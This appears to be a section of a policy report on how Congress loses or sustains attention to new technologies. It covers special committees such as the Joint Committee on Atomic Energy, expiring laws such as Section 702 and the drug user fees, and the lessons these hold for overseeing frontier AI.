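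In April 2026 House Republicans introduced a privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, which would broadly override state laws and allow no private lawsuits. At a subcommittee hearing on 3 June, members divided along party lines over preemption. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that by September one privacy specialist called the odds of a law that year "vanishingly small" and named catastrophic AI risk among the subjects competing for the few days left.

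In 2019, Kerry sorted the disputes over privacy by complexity and level of disagreement. He put preemption and private lawsuits among the "endgame" issues, where plenty of workable wording exists and the choice is purely political. If he is right, more hearings or better-informed members would not have produced a law. Passing one would have required the parties to trade strong federal protections for overriding state laws.

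Congress remained interested in technology companies after 2018 but moved to narrower subjects where the resistance was weaker. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and a 2025 law required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3. The House did not take it up, and the version that a House committee advanced in December 2025 left out the Senate's "duty of care", according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*.

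The Federal Trade Commission and the states now oversee privacy. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 under its existing powers, and twenty states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, by Kerry's count. These state laws have made a federal law harder to pass. In 2022 the main objection to preemption came from California, but now members from many other states would also have to vote to weaken protections their own legislatures have adopted.

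### Self-driving cars

Pressure for a law on self-driving cars came mainly from companies, which wanted permission to sell cars without steering wheels and did not want to follow different rules in each state. A driver's death in 2016 while his Tesla was steering itself also caused some alarm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 54 to 0 in July 2017, and the House passed it by voice vote on 6 September. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars. It would also have let a manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet existing federal standards, up from 2,500.

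The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill that October. Several Democratic senators then refused to let it pass quickly because they thought its safety requirements were too weak and wanted it to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration instead of court. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The pending bill would have loosened federal rules, so the crash helped its opponents. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to other legislation at the end of 2018, and it lapsed with that Congress.

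Meanwhile, the executive branch acted without Congress. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published voluntary guidance, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. By July 2026 the agency was also writing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

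Congress returned to self-driving cars in 2026 with a new SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would set safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without manual controls, and Waymo and carmakers supported it while unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive reports, though she said she expected a bipartisan law in the end. The Center for Auto Safety's Brooks (2026) had told the subcommittee in January that a draft of the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. The bill had gone no further by June, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

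Self-driving trucks did much better. On 22 May the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion highway bill that included the first federal framework for them. That committee handles commercial trucks, while Energy and Commerce handles cars. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said in June that it was still unclear whether Energy and Commerce would agree on a wider bill, or whether the Senate would take one up. The truck provisions benefited from being part of a periodic renewal of highway programs, which members of both parties want to pass.

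### The causes compared

| Possible cause | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Privacy | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other rules already in place | NIH guidelines | Older chemical and drug laws | Trade commission powers, state laws | Federal guidance, later crash reports |
| Dispute over preemption | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dispute over lawsuits | Minor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several committees involved | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
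| Visible disaster | None | None | A scandal, but no visible injuries | One death in 2018 |
| Danger later judged overstated | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Preemption was the biggest obstacle. It defeated the 2022 privacy bill almost by itself and divided members on the other two subjects where it came up. Companies often support federal regulation mainly because it would override state laws, so a bill without preemption can lose their support, while a bill with it can lose the votes of members whose states have laws to protect.

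Rules from the executive branch probably made legislation on recombinant DNA and self-driving cars somewhat less urgent. They also reduced the harm when Congress failed to act. Split jurisdiction looks less important than people often assume. Two House committees approved the same recombinant DNA bill within a month of each other, and the split let provisions on self-driving trucks advance while the car bill was stuck. The death in Tempe suggests that a disaster helps a bill only if the bill would plausibly have prevented it.

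The recombinant DNA bills, the 2022 privacy bill and the Senate's 2017 bill on self-driving cars all got through committee but never reached the floor. The nanotechnology bill passed the House twice but never came to a vote in the Senate. This fits the earlier finding that committees can handle many subjects at once and the floor only a few. The evidence for the second premise is weaker, because only recombinant DNA shows a clear spike and collapse in hearings. Committees keep taking up bills on privacy and self-driving cars eight or nine years after the first burst of interest, so Congress has failed to finish with these subjects rather than forgotten them.

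### Why these cases cannot prove a rule

This section includes these four cases because Congress failed to finish something in each, so readers can't infer from them how often that happens. Even if Congress had built lasting oversight for thirty of forty technologies that had alarmed it since the 1940s, the other ten would still supply four cases like these. Congress did keep returning to some technologies, including nuclear power, and later sections discuss how.

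A fair sample would select technologies by the attention they first received in Congress, regardless of what happened later. A researcher could search the Policy Agendas Project's summaries for every technology that received, say, at least five days of hearings in a two-year Congress. The researcher would then follow each technology for fifteen years, recording days of hearings, laws, and whether an agency had the powers and staff to supervise it. Technologies that specialists came to think posed little danger would need separate treatment, since fading attention is not a failure in those cases. Social media and self-driving cars would still be hard to classify because their fifteen years are not up.

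No study comes close to covering technology issues that left Congress's agenda. The nearest, by Spivak and colleagues, reviewed Congress's reactions to four biomedical breakthroughs. They chose these as precedents for human embryo editing, not because Congress had lost interest in them.

| Technology | Period studied | Bills and resolutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1969–1978 | 16 in 1977 and 1978 | No law |
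| In vitro fertilization | 1978–1982 | 32, of which 30 were tied to *Roe v. Wade* | No law regulating it |
| Human cloning | 1994–1998 | 19 | No ban, though the House later passed bans in 2001 and 2003 |
| Stem cells | 1998–2015 | About 120 | 22 passed Congress, 15 of them spending bills that restricted funding |

Only the stem cell debate led to a lasting federal restriction, a clause that Congress puts in a spending bill every year. Spivak and colleagues call such clauses "sticky" because members find it easier to renew one than to reopen the argument. They also doubt that inaction was always a mistake. Congress did not ban human cloning, yet no wave of cloning followed. They credit this to a lack of demand and to professional rules.

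The study's sample can't provide a failure rate for technology in general. It has only four cases, all from biomedicine, and three involve embryos, which drew in the fight over abortion. The study also counts bills, which are a poor measure of how much time members spent on a subject. Its periods can also be too short to catch a late response. The period for in vitro fertilization ends in 1982, ten years before Congress passed a law requiring fertility clinics to report their success rates.

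## Committees devoted to one subject

None of the four technologies on which Congress left its work unfinished had a committee of its own. Self-driving cars shared a committee with health care, energy and telephones, so a chair who lost interest could turn to something else. The chair of a committee with only one subject cannot do that. Creating such a committee is therefore the most obvious way to prove the fifth premise of the pessimistic argument wrong, that Congress will build nothing to keep itself engaged once interest falls. Congress has created committees of this kind for atomic energy, intelligence and global warming. Those for atomic energy and intelligence outlasted the alarm that produced them by decades, while the one for global warming ended within four years.

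### What a committee's powers consist of

The House had 20 standing committees and two select committees in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). The Senate had 16 standing committees and four select or special ones, and the two chambers shared four joint committees.

| | Standing | Select or special | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One chamber | One chamber | Both chambers |
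| Source of authority | Chamber rules | Usually a separate resolution | A law or a resolution of both chambers |
| Can report bills | Yes | Only if its resolution allows it | Normally no |
| Can issue subpoenas | Yes | If its resolution allows it | If its founding text allows it |
| Duration | Permanent | Often temporary | Usually permanent |

A committee's staffing depends on its funding, which its chamber normally approves every two years. A select committee with powerful supporters can therefore be better staffed than a neglected standing committee. A select committee is also easier to close, because a temporary House committee expires at the end of a Congress unless the next House renews it.

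The power to report bills matters most to the people a committee oversees. An agency that annoys a committee with this power risks having its statute rewritten, whereas a committee without it can only embarrass the agency. The House sometimes gives this power to a temporary committee, but must then decide how long the committee will last and how it will share bills with the standing committees. Even then, the committee cannot guarantee that its bills will win a majority on the floor or agreement from the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority*.

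### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

A month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy. President Truman's allies in the House blocked it because they wanted to keep the subject in the existing committees. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and later regulated its reactors, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it.

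The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the joint committee's unusual powers. The committee, which had nine members from each chamber, received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. It could also report legislation, which no other permanent joint committee in modern times has been able to do. The committee sent the same text to the House and the Senate, and its own members negotiated a compromise if the two passed different versions, though this was seldom necessary.

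The 1946 act also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its work. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic activities and required every other agency to give the committee any information it requested about atomic energy. Senator Stuart Symington spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

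The committee averaged about 20 staff, while the law allowed most standing committees four professionals and six clerks. Few members left, because they did not have to give up another committee seat to join and could stay as long as they liked.

The committee used these powers cautiously at first. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called its role relatively passive until late 1949. It then began pressing the commission to expand, first in weapons and later in civilian power. From 1955 it wrote an annual authorization bill for parts of the commission's program, and by 1963 the bill covered everything the commission did. The committee therefore held regular hearings on reactors and weapons, whether or not atomic energy was in the news. It also survived four changes of party control in Congress.

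The committee's use of all this attention was less impressive. Nearly all its members wanted more nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Green and Rosenthal thought this shared mission explained much of its influence. The committee defended the commission's budget against the House Appropriations Committee and started projects that presidents opposed. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program.

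The committee did sometimes act on safety. In 1956 the commission approved an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts, and the joint committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, objected strongly. The next year the committee wrote a law that made the advisers' reports on reactors public and limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

By the early 1970s some members of the committee had begun to doubt its mission, and groups worried about reactor safety were attacking the commission for promoting an industry it was supposed to regulate. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new agency. That year the House also told its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programs, so critics could take their complaints to another committee. Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the joint committee a "huckster for the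 nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished the committee in August 1977.

The joint committee shows that Congress can follow a technical subject closely for thirty years. It also had a policy monopoly, because secrecy kept other committees from having the same information and few other members knew much about atomic energy. A new committee on AI could not expect the same deference, since AI companies already lobby many members and fifteen committees have a claim on the subject. It also could not copy a power the joint committee relied on, which was to hold up certain agency decisions while Congress considered blocking them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

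### The intelligence committees

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. The next month the Senate set up a temporary select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. Over about fifteen months the Church Committee documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, the FBI's campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr., and a program that gave the National Security Agency copies of millions of private telegrams.

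The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, within weeks of the Church Committee's final report. The House did not create its own until July 1977, after a parallel investigation had ended in a quarrel over its report, which leaked to the press. Although the House panel is called the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, it has subcommittees and works much like a standing committee.

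Both chambers copied the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the Atomic Energy Act. They also gave their new intelligence committees power over bills, chiefly the agencies' annual authorization. Congress had barely supervised the CIA in the 1940s and 1950s. Since 1977 members and cleared staff have reviewed its programs and budget every year, through five changes of majority in the House.

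Only these committees could have done some of this work. Senate staff spent years going through more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. Their summary, published in December 2014, concluded that the agency had given Congress and the White House inaccurate information about how brutal the interrogations were and what they had achieved.

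The committees have been much worse at discovering trouble early. Their legal right to information helps them less when an agency has something to hide. In January 1986 President Reagan told the CIA not to notify them of arms sales to Iran, and most members learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. From 2001 only a few members knew that the National Security Agency was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants, until the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005. CIA employees also searched computers that the Senate staff were using for the interrogation study.

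The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It said the committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job, according to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). Part of the problem was that the intelligence committees authorize the agencies' programs, but the appropriations committees fund them. No annual intelligence authorization became law for fiscal years 2006 to 2009, and the agencies kept working.

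The 9/11 Commission wanted either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that authorized and funded intelligence. The Senate reorganized some of its committees in October 2004 but adopted neither idea. The intelligence committees may be better at oversight than the public record suggests, because their failures reach the newspapers while the problems they fix quietly stay classified. Outsiders cannot tell how many problems they have fixed this way.

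### The global warming committee

Nancy Pelosi became speaker of the House in January 2007 and wanted a new committee to draw attention to global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce and often protected the carmakers in his Michigan district, objected. Under a compromise, Pelosi got her committee, but it could not write or amend bills (Lewallen 2012, *Incentives and Competition for Information in Congress*). The House resolution, reproduced on the archived site of the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, limited the committee to investigating, studying and making recommendations.

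Its chairman, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, actively used the powers he had. In 2008 the committee subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases. It held 80 hearings and briefings over its lifetime, according to Senator Markey's office (*Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming*). Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, found that it held more hearings on climate change and alternative energy than any other committee and called different witnesses.

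Nine of the 15 standing committees in Lewallen's 2012 study gave energy and the environment a larger share of their hearings in 2007 than they had on average from 2001 to 2006. Many theories of Congress predict that other committees would have done less, since the new panel was collecting the information for them. Lewallen thinks they were protecting their turf and reputations.

The increase was small. Multiplying Lewallen's shares by each committee's number of hearings gives about 72 energy and environment hearings in the standing committees in 2006 (8.9% of all their hearings) and 86 in 2007 (9.1%). Dingell's committee devoted a larger share of its hearings to these subjects but held 11 of them, down from 18, because it met less often. The evidence of an increase is stronger for hearings on global warming itself. The six committees that regularly dealt with energy or the environment held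 13 in 2007, up from roughly three a year. But Democrats, who cared more about the subject, had just taken control of the House, which could also explain the increase. When they retook the House in 2019, its committees held 13 climate hearings within about two months, AIP reported.

Supporters credited Markey's committee with helping to pass a fuel efficiency law and, in the House, a climate bill that later died in the Senate. The committee could not report either bill to the House floor. Markey had more direct influence on the climate bill as chair of the Energy and Commerce subcommittee responsible for it.

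Pelosi had to renew the select committee after the 2008 election, according to EESI (2008), an environmental policy institute. Republicans won the House in 2010 and declined to renew it. Their spokesman called it "duplicative and unnecessary" and put its cost at $2 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2010). The committee's senior Republican, Jim Sensenbrenner, was skeptical at first but regretted its end because it had given both parties a forum. Inside Climate News' *Storms Drown Out Markey Committee’s Swan Song* reported that few members came to the last hearing. Democrats created another climate committee in 2019, again without power over bills, and it ended when Republicans took the House in 2023.

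### One committee or many

Political scientists disagree about whether a subject is better off with one responsible committee. Adam Sheingate's *Structure and Opportunity* (2006) studied thirty years of congressional hearings on biotechnology. Committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones, though the effect varied widely even within one policy area. An earlier conference paper, *Structure and Opportunity* (2005), found the effect strongest in biomedical research, such as stem cells and cloning. Broad committees were probably more active because their chairs can present almost any new technology as part of something the committee already handles.

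How Congress judges a technology is connected to which committees take it up. The United States promotes genetically modified crops but has been cautious about stem cells and cloning. *Promotion Versus Precaution* (Sheingate 2006) found that different committees held the hearings on these technologies, and that the attention to risks and benefits differed too. Committees could also differ on frontier AI, with an armed services committee treating it as a weapon and a commerce committee treating it as an export industry.

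Overlap also helps ambitious chairs expand their committees' reach. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that strict rules determine who receives a bill, but that chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings without one. Chairs use these hearings to claim new subjects and to force reluctant rivals to act. Feinstein wants more overlap for a similar reason. He compiled over 14,000 "infractions", agency actions that a committee might investigate, and found that those that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Committees may pick cases where the agency was already inclined to change, which would inflate the figure.

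The contrary evidence comes from a survey of federal executives. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Clinton, Lewis and Selin surveyed executives in 2007 and 2008 and got answers from 2,225 of them, in 128 agencies and bureaus. The executives rated how much influence Congress and the White House each had over their agency's policy. The more committees that dealt with an agency, the more influence the White House had relative to Congress. A president can act alone, while several committees have to agree on a response, and each may leave the work to the others. The Department of Homeland Security is the notorious example of divided oversight, with 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing it.

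These are executives' impressions from a single Congress, and presidents may simply take more interest in agencies that many committees watch. But the circumstances resemble those of 2027, when a Democratic Congress will again face a Republican president in his last two years.

The two sides mostly measure different things. When many committees share a subject, a hearing is more likely, but Congress is less likely to get what it wants afterward. Plenty of committees can already hold hearings on AI, but neither chamber has one that is required to follow up.

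### Why some committees last

| | Atomic energy | Intelligence | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1946–1977 | Since 1976 (Senate) and 1977 (House) | 2007–2011 |
| Founding text | Law | Resolution of each chamber | House resolution |
| Power to report bills | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty on agencies to keep it informed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual bill | From 1955 | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Changes of House majority survived | Four | Five | None |

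Congress abolished the atomic energy committee even though a law had created it, while the intelligence committees have lasted without a founding law. All of them had the power to report bills and an annual bill to write, so abolishing one meant moving that work elsewhere, which took years in the case of atomic energy. The House, however, could end the global warming committee by not renewing it.

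Three cases are too few to separate the effect of these powers from the effect of the subjects. Atomic weapons and intelligence involved secrets that both parties wanted to protect, whereas climate change divided them. If AI becomes a partisan issue, a committee with every legal power might still lose its staff and its best members when the majority changes.

A weak committee can grow into a strong one. Lewallen lists homeland security and Indian affairs among the subjects that began with a select committee and later got a permanent one. But an existing committee has to give up jurisdiction for that to happen, and Dingell's resistance in 2007 shows how hard a chair will fight to keep it. The AI committees that members proposed in 2026 face the same obstacle.

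A permanent AI committee would not be enough to sustain oversight if its members saw their job as helping American AI companies win. The atomic energy committee knew more about reactors than anyone else in Congress, and for most of its existence it used that knowledge to get them built. Its work still had some value, since later critics could use the safety reports it made public in 1957. But sustained pressure over safety came largely from outside the committee, and it changed policy only once the committee had lost its monopoly on the subject. Oversight of AI would need a committee whose members do not all want the same thing from the industry, and at least one other committee with the right to see the same documents.

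## Laws that force Congress to return to a subject

The atomic energy and intelligence committees each wrote an annual bill, so their members had to return to the subject every year whether or not it was in the news. A statute can have a similar effect without a special committee if it sets a power or source of money to expire unless Congress acts. Whether such a deadline works depends mostly on who is hurt when Congress misses it. Congress has renewed the expiring fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) six times, but it let a security program for chemical plants end in July 2023, days after the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

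### How much business is compulsory

The political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue that members cannot easily put off much of their work. *Assignment of Bills across Issue Types* (2013), an appendix to their book, classes an issue as recurring if policy would change when Congress does nothing. Appropriations are the clearest example, since most agencies have to stop much of their work without them. Expiring laws are the other large group. On most other subjects, inaction leaves policy as it is, so members who oppose a privacy bill, for example, win by preventing a vote.

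Members set many of these deadlines themselves. *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (Adler and Wilkerson, 2013) describes temporary laws as part of how Congress copes with having too little time. With an end date, a committee knows years ahead when it will have to make room for a subject, and members who lost an argument get another chance. Representative Thomas Tudor Tucker said in 1789, during the First Congress, that only an unchanging object in unchanging circumstances could justify a perpetual law, a condition frontier AI certainly doesn't meet.

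Adler and Wilkerson measured this business by searching the titles and summaries of bills for words such as "appropriation" and then sorting the results. They also quote a rougher estimate that a Senate committee staff member gave John Kingdon: "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation." That was one person's impression of one committee's work. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 308 authorizations due to expire during 2026, more than the number of laws Congress passes in an average year.

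Congress keeps up, as far as it does, by renewing many things in one law. Adler and Wilkerson report in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that the number of laws per two-year Congress fell from about 750 in the 1940s and 1950s to about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. Over the same period, the pages of legislation rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000, so the average law grew from about three and a half pages to thirteen or more. They also found that floor consideration of recurring issues tends to be less partisan.

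This recurring business is an obstacle for a new subject like frontier AI. Renewing the FDA's drug fees will take up committee time in 2027 that members might have spent on AI. But if Congress passed an AI law whose expiration would matter, AI would become recurring business too.

### What happens when the date passes

Five devices bring a subject back to Congress on a schedule, and they differ a great deal in force.

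An expiring authorization of appropriations sets out how much Congress expects to spend on a program and for which years. After those years, the agency normally keeps its legal powers, and Congress often continues to fund the program.

A sunset clause ends a power itself, such as the authority to run a project or collect a fee, and not just the authorization of appropriations for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* covers expiring powers of this kind and generally leaves out expired authorizations of appropriations.

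A user fee with a renewal date works like a sunset clause, because the agency loses that income unless Congress renews the fee. An annual must-pass bill instead brings Congress back because it contains so many small authorities and projects that nearly every member has a reason to want it enacted. The last device is a report that an agency owes Congress every year or every few months. It gives a committee information, but no funding or authority lapses if the report is late or nobody reads it.

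| Device | What happens if the date passes | Who is hurt first |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring authorization of appropriations | The program usually continues | Hardly anyone |
| Sunset clause | The legal power ends | Those who use the power or rely on it |
| User fee with a renewal date | The agency loses income, then staff | Companies waiting for decisions |
| Annual must-pass bill | Bonuses lapse and projects wait | Service members, contractors, districts with bases |
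| Report owed to Congress | Nothing ends | Nobody outside the committee |

Congress can strengthen a reporting requirement by withholding money until the report arrives. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, it withheld part of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over material on its strikes against boats.

### Drug fees and the defense bill

Before 1992 the FDA depended on appropriations to pay its drug reviewers, and companies complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies fees in return for commitments on how quickly it would finish reviews. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for most of the drug review program. Congress authorizes the fees for five years at a time.

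For each renewal, the FDA negotiates the next set of commitments with the industry, consults patients and other groups, and sends its recommendations to Congress in January of the final year. Two committees then have about eight months to act. If they miss the deadline, the FDA loses the money that pays its reviewers and companies' applications wait, so the best-funded lobbyists on the subject want Congress to act on time.

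Members have used these renewals to pass other measures. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had been withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart attacks, they added new powers for the FDA to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Congress might well have taken years longer to pass those powers as a separate bill. In 2022, however, Congress passed the renewal on the last possible day, in a stopgap funding law that left out most of the policy changes the committees had prepared. The current authority expires at the end of September 2027.

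A drawback of the fees is that the companies the FDA regulates help write its performance goals every five years, and those goals are mostly about speed. An AI agency funded by fees from five or six firms would be even more exposed to industry influence, since each firm would supply a large part of its budget.

Congress deliberately made the defense authorization annual. Until the late 1950s, the armed services committees gave most military programs open-ended authority, and the appropriations committees made the yearly funding decisions. A 1959 law required specific authorization for purchases of aircraft, missiles and ships, and Congress later extended the requirement to most of the defense budget. It has enacted a defense authorization every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees question the military's leaders each spring, even in years without a crisis, because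 they have to write a bill by the summer.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, has a sunset clause that worked for sixteen years and then went wrong. The section lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages.

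Congress renewed Section 702 of FISA in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Most members would normally have stayed away from such a secret program, but its end dates forced them to debate it and the agencies to defend it in public. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data into law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's own count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline can explain only part of the drop, because the FBI had begun tightening its rules before Congress made them binding.

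The 2024 renewal lasted only two years. When it ran out in April 2026, Congress postponed the date without settling the main dispute, whether the FBI should need a warrant for these searches. President Trump also tried to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026). Democratic support then collapsed because he chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The authority lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

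Collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorizations already in force last until they expire. Members of Congress and their aides have said that the surveillance court granted a one-year authorization in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

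The lapse would therefore have practical effect only when the grace period ends, about ten weeks into the new Congress. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the authority before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that one plan was to use the annual defense bill. Privacy groups object that this would avoid a proper debate, and negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November. A grace period like this one is sensible for any program that people depend on, but it also gives Congress much less reason to fear missing the official deadline.

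### Programs that lapsed

The chemical plant program had no such influential defenders. After 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required more than 3,000 plants with dangerous chemicals to have security plans, inspected the plants and checked workers' names against the government's terrorist watch list. The program had always run on temporary authority. In July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to passing the extension in the Senate without debate. Senate leaders did not give it floor time, and on 28 July the government lost the power to inspect the plants or enforce their security plans. More than two years later, Congress had not restored that power.

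Chemical companies had lobbied for renewal, but the lapse made little difference to their daily operations, and many kept their fences and guards anyway. People living near plants whose security got worse were at risk but had no way of knowing. The public would be just as unlikely to notice if authority to inspect AI labs ran out, and some labs would welcome the lapse.

Paul has also held up the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information on cyberattacks with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, after ten years, and Congress has since revived it intermittently through short-term funding laws. Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment against government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing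 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House committee unanimously approved its own ten-year renewal.

The latest stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators on the defense bill to include a ten-year renewal, which was in the House version but not the Senate's. A deadline is supposed to mobilize powerful groups that would lose if the law lapsed, but for over a year these groups have won only postponements.

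The short extensions have prevented most of the damage, but they have probably also removed much of the urgency. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information on threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change among existing members, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. He also wants the law's definitions updated for AI, for instance to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A full renewal in 2025 would have been a natural time to do that, but the deadline has come around several times without any change to the definitions.

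Expired authorizations of appropriations are the largest group of missed deadlines by far. At the start of fiscal 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted 1,447 of them and linked 512 to $494 billion in appropriations for that year. Three years earlier, CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* listed 1,108, with 428 linked to $510 billion. The number of expired authorizations rose by 31% between the two counts, while the money hardly changed. In its fiscal 2024 count, CBO estimated that 49% had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980.

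Much of this money pays for programs that nobody intends to end. Veterans' medical care was funded for more than two decades after its authorization expired in 1998. The appropriations committees still review the spending every year, but the committees that know the subject in detail no longer have a regular reason to rewrite the law. A statute requires the Budget Office to send Congress its list every year, yet the number of expired authorizations has kept growing.

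### AI in the defense bill

Most of what Congress has enacted on AI has passed as part of the annual defense bill. The fiscal 2019 act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in March 2021 and then closed. The fiscal 2021 act included a bill on AI research that also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. A bill on AI alone probably would not have won two-thirds of both chambers then, and probably would not now.

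*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes the main AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, which Congress passed in December 2025. Intelligence agencies must track the safety, efficacy and fairness of their AI models and apply similar testing standards to publicly available models they use. They may not force a vendor to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. The act also requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on more advanced future systems, which must report to Congress early in 2027.

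These provisions concern the government's own use of AI. None of them requires a company to test a model before releasing it to the public or to report an incident in its own labs. This is because the armed services and intelligence committees have jurisdiction to put rules for the agencies they oversee into the bill, but a provision on commercial AI normally needs the consent of the committees that handle commerce.

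The Future of AI Innovation Act, a modest bill, failed that test in 2024. It would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and had it develop voluntary standards with industry. The bill had sponsors from both parties and broad industry support, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the defense bill, but a few Republican senators resisted, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Commerce Committee. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported in February 2026 that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were about to reintroduce it for the renamed institute.

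Nobody was hurt when the bill was left out of must-pass legislation, because the institute kept working without a statute. The bill's supporters therefore had no deadline after which things would get worse. Congress has to pass a must-pass bill because of what is already in it, so the sponsor of a new provision has no leverage unless leaving the provision out would lose votes.

### What deadlines cost

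When Congress must renew a law, politicians can block the renewal to gain leverage on other issues. Disputes that were partly or wholly about something else blocked renewal of both Section 702 and the cybersecurity law. A sunset clause in an AI law would give the same leverage to a senator with a grievance over online speech or a president who wanted something unrelated. In the Senate, one determined chairman may be enough to block renewal.

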